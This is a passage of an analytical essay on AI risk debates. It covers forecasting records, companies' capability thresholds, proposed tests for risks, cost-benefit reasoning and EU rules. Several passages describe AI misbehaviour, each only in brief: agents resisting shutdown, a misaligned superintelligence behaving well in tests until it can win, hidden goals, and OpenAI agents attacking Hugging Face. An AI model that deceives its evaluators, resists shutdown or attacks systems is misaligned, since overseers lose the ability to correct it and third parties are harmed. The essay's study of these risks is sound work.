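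The 2023 participants had also recorded how that result would affect their estimates. Among the concerned participants, the median probability of existential catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' estimates would hardly have changed. By those answers, the breakthrough was slightly reassuring or irrelevant, yet Dwarkesh Patel gave progress in mathematics as a major reason for expecting superintelligence sooner. We can see this conflict only because the 2023 answers were written down. Perhaps those answers were careless, or perhaps people are now reading too much into mathematics.

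A failed prediction should count against the premise behind it, not against everything its author believes. For example, forecasters greatly overestimated how many biology novices would finish the laboratory tasks with AI's help. That is good evidence against inferring laboratory skill from test scores, but little evidence about an AI takeover. Recent results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also cites an analysis that found AI had drawn level with superforecasters. The prediction hasn't clearly failed, because matching superforecasters isn't outperforming them, but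 "meaningfully" needs a numerical threshold before the next competition.

So far, accuracy scores don't show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups, which had disagreed widely about extinction, were about equally accurate overall.

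### Capability thresholds

A sceptic and a worried reader may never agree on how likely a risk is, but they could still agree on what a company should do if its model passed a certain test. AI companies' safety frameworks apply this idea through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company commits to act, for example by strengthening its security or delaying a release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company should plan its response to evidence of danger. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and links the two with an if-then rule. For example, if a model gives novices more than a certain amount of help with a biological weapon, then its safeguards must block a certain share of such requests.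 If the company can't meet the standard, it pauses development or release until it can.

Crossing a threshold doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a company can deliberately set the threshold low so that it acts before anyone has strong evidence. Judgments like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* could help to set the level. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would change if AI reached certain test scores, and if governments and companies introduced certain safeguards. The experts expected such scores to raise the risk substantially. But the disappointing laboratory results show that a threshold based on written tests may trigger too early.

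Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measured the companies' written commitments, not their behavior. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall has causes other than scientific difficulty.

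The main weakness for an outsider is that the same company often writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can change the rule. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Several compared their risk with that of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

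Companies need to be able to revise thresholds, because tests become outdated and some turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company is most tempted to revise a threshold when its model is about to cross it. A published record of every change, with reasons, would help outsiders tell corrections from weakened commitments. It would help more if changes applied only to later models and an independent evaluator decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have passed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which shows how important that decision can be.

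The law only partly solves this problem. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but a vaguer framework is harder to violate. The European Union's Code of Practice specifies some of what a framework must contain, so companies that sign it can't avoid obligations as easily by promising less.

### Tests for the main risks

New evidence can change a risk's class, for example by showing that less capable AI can carry out a step that seemed to need superintelligence. But most evidence only changes how likely a step looks.

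The table lists proposed tests for the main risks. Anyone who uses a test should add a deadline, a judge, and a likelihood ratio for each possible result.

| Risk | Present class | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using AI | Observed | Bank records show that AI scams succeed more often than similar scams without AI | Matched cases show no difference in success or losses |
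| Deepfakes change who wins a national election | Intermediate | Trials with real ads shift votes by more than the margin in close races | Trials able to detect a one-point shift find none |
| AI-assisted attack shuts a hospital for days | Intermediate | Investigators trace such an outage to an attack in which AI did part of the work (becomes observed) | Hospital outages stay rare for years as AI gets better at hacking |
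| AI-assisted attack causes a long national blackout | Intermediate | Agents reach many power companies' control systems in a realistic exercise | Operators facing such agents restore power by hand within days |
| Biological attack with mass casualties | Intermediate | A large laboratory trial with current models finds substantial uplift | A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of success finds no benefit |
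| People lose influence over one country | Intermediate | AI does most work there, and large majorities repeatedly fail to change policy | A government that needs few workers still loses elections and gives up power |
| AI-enabled coup | Intermediate | An army deploys AI forces that one person can command | Auditors reliably find loyalties that another team has hidden in models |
| Bounded loss of control | Intermediate | Agents in ordinary use notice a shutdown and act to prevent it | Agents with a motive and a chance to resist shutdown accept it, without recognising the test |
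| Permanent collapse after a cyberattack | Superintelligence-dependent | Strong evidence that societies couldn't restart basic industry after a long blackout (becomes intermediate) | Isolated regions restart power and production without outside help |
| AI takeover | Superintelligence-dependent | Many human-level agents survive an organised effort to remove them (a step towards intermediate) | Researchers reliably detect hidden goals, and find none in the most capable models |

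An observed risk remains observed unless its documentation turns out to be wrong. Evidence can still change estimates of how large the risk is and how much of it AI caused, so the fraud tests use comparisons rather than counts of additional cases.

A null result can be evidence that a risk is lower, so researchers should plan for one as carefully as for an alarming result. For the shutdown test, they could publish the scenarios and number of attempts beforehand, and first check that their method catches a model trained to resist shutdown. If it does, and ordinary models from several developers never resist, worried readers should lower their risk estimates for models of that kind. If the method misses the trained model, a null result for ordinary models is almost no evidence of lower risk.

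### Claims that no near-term result could refute

Some claims about AI are compatible with anything that could happen in the next few years. "Superintelligence will arrive eventually" is one, because it has no deadline. Paul Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover within three years has a deadline but no probability. Even if "high" meant 25%, three years without a takeover would have been only weak evidence against his view, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75 relative to a view that ruled takeover out.

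A misaligned superintelligence might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so it is reasonable to treat good behaviour in tests as only weak evidence against the danger, particularly from a model that can recognise tests. Good behaviour would be no evidence if it were equally likely whether or not the AI was dangerous, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Bad behaviour would then also have a ratio of 1. So someone who says that no reassuring test could count against the danger must also give up the Hugging Face attack as evidence for it.

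Sceptics can make the same mistake. If they assume that machines can't have objectives of their own, and so treat every incident as a security failure, no incident could count as evidence of misalignment. No result before 2030 could show that a collapse was permanent either, because under the 2023 study's definition people would have to wait a million years to find out.

*Why They Disagree* divides the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experiments can test factual and causal premises, but they can't settle what "intelligence" should mean, or whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. A claim that rests on a definitional or moral premise may still be right, and people can still give reasons for or against it.

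People who hold an untestable claim can often commit to a related testable one. Yudkowsky and Soares can't test what a superintelligence would do before one exists, but their argument relies heavily on the claim that training can't reliably produce the goals developers intend. They could say now which result on today's models would count against that claim. Sceptics who expect people to contain early failures could likewise say how much damage, or how many weeks without detection, would prove them wrong.

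## What the sorting should and should not decide

A risk's class doesn't settle how much money or attention the risk deserves. That depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much people would lose by waiting to deal with it.

### A calculation across the three classes

Suppose a government can start a programme against a risk now or in five years. Let p be the probability of the harm, S its size, and e the share of the harm that the programme would prevent. Starting now instead of later then gains

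p × S × (e_now − e_later)

The table applies this to three risks, using invented numbers and assuming that the programmes cost the same.

| Risk | Class | Probability | Loss | Share prevented, starting now | Share prevented, starting in five years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using AI | Observed | 100% | $200 billion | 10% | 5% | $10 billion |
| Long national blackout | Intermediate | 5% | $2 trillion | 20% | 15% | $5 billion |
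| AI takeover | Superintelligence-dependent | 0.1% | $1,000 trillion | 2% | 1% | $10 billion |

Fraud and takeover come out equal, although fraud happens every day and takeover may never happen. If the probability of takeover were 1% instead of 0.1%, starting the takeover programme now would gain $100 billion. But if nobody could do useful work on takeover until more advanced systems existed, starting now would gain nothing, however bad a takeover would be. Someone can therefore think takeover is the worst risk and still consistently spend money on fraud first. What early work would achieve is as uncertain as the probability of takeover and matters as much to the result, but people argue about it much less.

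The calculation also leaves out rights. A man wrongly arrested because of faulty software has a claim to redress, and that claim is no weaker because a blackout would do more harm. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, objects that cost-benefit sums leave no room for principles of this kind.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

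Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, because no present concern can outweigh the result. In the table, counting future generations might make the loss from a takeover a million times larger. The takeover programme would then tie with the fraud programme even if the probability of takeover were one in a billion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet choosing one over the other changes the answer a thousandfold. With stakes that large, people could justify almost any project by guessing that it has a tiny chance of saving the future.

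A project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction might also have a tiny chance of making it more likely, and that chance would count just as heavily against the project. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size.

This objection is much weaker when the probability isn't tiny and the sum includes only people alive today. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2–10%. That estimate could easily be ten times too high, but the expected loss would still be very large.

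A sensible check is to leave future generations out of the calculation, lower the probability tenfold, and see whether the programme still looks worthwhile. Future people still matter, but a programme that passes only by counting trillions of them depends on a number nobody can verify.

### Whether "speculative" risks should come second

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not rely on such calculations at all. They call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could help settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are.

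By this definition, catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss. It depends on assumptions about AI that may be false and that research could test. The speculative category overlaps with superintelligence-dependent risks, but it classifies risks by what people know about them rather than by the kind of machine the harm requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, harms such as inequality, job losses and the decline of the free press will matter far more than catastrophes, but they don't say that governments should ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project interprets their position as advice to put speculative risks second, and disagrees.

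One objection is that the distinction may not make sense, because some risks are harder to estimate than others but there is no sharp line between them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle much of that question too. No one has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust either, although Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of trust as a serious concern.

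The AI Futures Project thinks it would be a mistake to put speculative risks second, even if the line between them and near-term risks were sharp. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. Governments that waited for proof lost time they needed.

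COVID-19 is a favourable example because the threat was real, whereas the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which the AI Futures Project mentions, proved unfounded. But preparing for ten such scares can be worthwhile even if only one is real, as long as the preparations are cheap.

The asteroid example is a better argument against putting speculative risks second than for it. Astronomers took more measurements instead of moving on to more certain dangers, because measurements could settle a question that mattered. That a risk is speculative is a good reason to start with research, but little reason to consider the risk less important. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

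People still disagree about how much time there will be to respond. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact of YR4. If a defence against dangerous AI takes five years to build, and work starts only when clear evidence arrives two years before the harm, the defence will be ready three years too late. This is the evidence dilemma again, which the AI Futures Project compares to antibiotic resistance and climate change, where people now wish earlier generations had acted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to see a danger coming and respond.

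### Policies that hold up under many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the two sides to agree soon, and they don't think governments can simply compromise between them, because a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, a government could let only a few licensed companies build powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. This would make a superintelligence easier to monitor, but it would also concentrate power, and many services would come to depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their underlying assumptions turned out to be wrong.

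Most of the policies they recommend build resilience, the capacity to limit damage from a shock and recover from it. They sort these policies into four groups:

- **Protecting institutions**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building knowledge and capacity**, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government.
- **Practical defences**, including early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers.
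- **Spreading AI and control over it more widely**, through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three groups would help whatever happens. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

Being ready to change course means knowing what evidence to look for. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe how they plan to look for it. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their new non-profit, STABL, will regularly give AI agents open-ended research to do. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected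 the papers the agents wrote. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would be an early warning even for people who doubt that superintelligence is near.

The AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies and considers the other side "maybe 75% allies". It mainly doubts whether defences designed for human criminals would work against a much more capable AI. A good password stops most hackers but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Looking for policies that hold up in every future has this limit, because a policy can be harmless in all of them and still be far too weak in the worst one.

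Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that resilience is also hard to put into practice. It needs action from many agencies, hospitals and power companies, and the US government has so far done little, even where both sides agree. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to the best models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are close behind. That is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a few months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to fix their software.

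### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Loi and colleagues argue that treating imagined disasters as calculable draws attention and resources away from the concrete harms of AI. They note that Open Philanthropy, which has close links to people worried about extinction, has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. They also think distant catastrophes are a convenient subject for companies because they don't threaten current profits.

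In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), an opinion piece in The Intercept, describes talk of existential risk as a "highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. Lennard points out that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. The executives' motives and timing are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that the warnings affected how people dealt with other harms.

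The distraction claim could be about public concern, money or legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. They assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

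The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means no reported result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
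| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not appear in the larger Study 3. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less worried about bias or lost jobs.

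The survey doesn't refute the whole claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms, although the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as showing that the claim "simply is not true". Participants saw headlines once, and they could raise their rating of one risk without lowering another. But a senator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about extinction can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software. A survey also can't detect whether companies use warnings about extinction to lobby against rules on present harms, because such lobbying could succeed without any change in public opinion.

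There is some rough evidence about research and legislation. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that papers on problems such as bias outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI, compared with perhaps 125 working on alignment at all companies combined. Most AI bills in US states were about subjects such as privacy, bias and child pornography, and no law about catastrophic misalignment had passed. (California has since passed one that covers catastrophic risks.)

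These counts make it hard to argue that work on extinction has crowded out work on present harms. But they come from a group that wants more attention paid to extinction, and they don't measure how much work on present harms there would have been without the work on extinction. Similarly, the $336 million was diverted only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on present harms. A better test would compare companies' lobbying records with their public warnings and check whether rules on present harms failed more often when legislators were busy with catastrophic risks.

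Campaigners may have a different reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a communications agency, found that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public engagement. People became more concerned when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this finding is right, extinction is a poor subject for a campaign, but it doesn't follow that talking about extinction draws attention away from anything else.

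### How the EU's Code draws the line

European Union law covers both kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act is binding, and in July 2025 the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can choose to follow to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could spread across society.

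A company that signs the Code must look for any systemic risks that its model poses, including risks to health, public security and fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It must also assess four specific risks in every case. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists these as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions.

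This list includes risks from all three classes. People already use AI in cyberattacks, a mass-casualty biological attack with AI is an intermediate risk, and strict loss of control depends on superintelligence. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger. If it finds the danger unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing models.

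Samwald and colleagues justify including poorly understood risks by the precautionary principle, which they consider particularly important where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. They want companies to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. By this reasoning, companies should assess loss of control even though Uuk and colleagues describe it as "weakly plausible". This seems sensible, because an assessment is far less burdensome than a ban and can produce some of the missing evidence. Loss of control was on the list a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and requiring an assessment only after such an attack would have been too late to help prevent it.

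Early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights, but the final version does not include them among the four risks that companies must always assess. This change is weak evidence that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, because companies must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, and other parts of the AI Act contain rules for AI used in hiring, lending and policing.

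### Measures for several classes, and for one

In November 2025, the two sides of the dispute over speculative risk published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on transparency, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, and that secret, rapid AI progress inside a company would be dangerous.

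Incident reporting, for example, helps with all three classes. If a hospital reports that AI agents broke into its network, other hospitals can fix the same weakness. Reports of near misses at power companies would show how close a long blackout might be. A report that agents had resisted shutdown would be evidence about one of the steps towards a takeover.

Companies that sign the Code must report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald and colleagues add that companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident.

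The rules don't clearly cover every important case. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Legal uncertainty may partly explain this. Both incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and prompt reports would have been most useful before that attack.

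Independent testing also serves several purposes, since outside evaluators can check whether a model is biased, helps with weapons or shows signs of hidden goals. The Code requires outside evaluation, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A company can skip it if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

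Some measures make sense only if superintelligence is near. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment, instead of in the next few years. If it would not have arrived before 2060 even without the agreement, the two countries would have paid for years of inspections and given up useful AI to prevent something that wasn't imminent. The AI Futures Project replies that international limits would also help now by slowing the concentration of power in a few companies.

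Governments that don't sign such a treaty now can still develop ways to check how other countries use their AI chips, which costs much less than slowing AI development. They can also agree on what evidence would make them negotiate limits, such as AI research that keeps accelerating without a matching increase in computing power. Verification methods take years to develop, so work on them would have to begin well before that evidence appeared.
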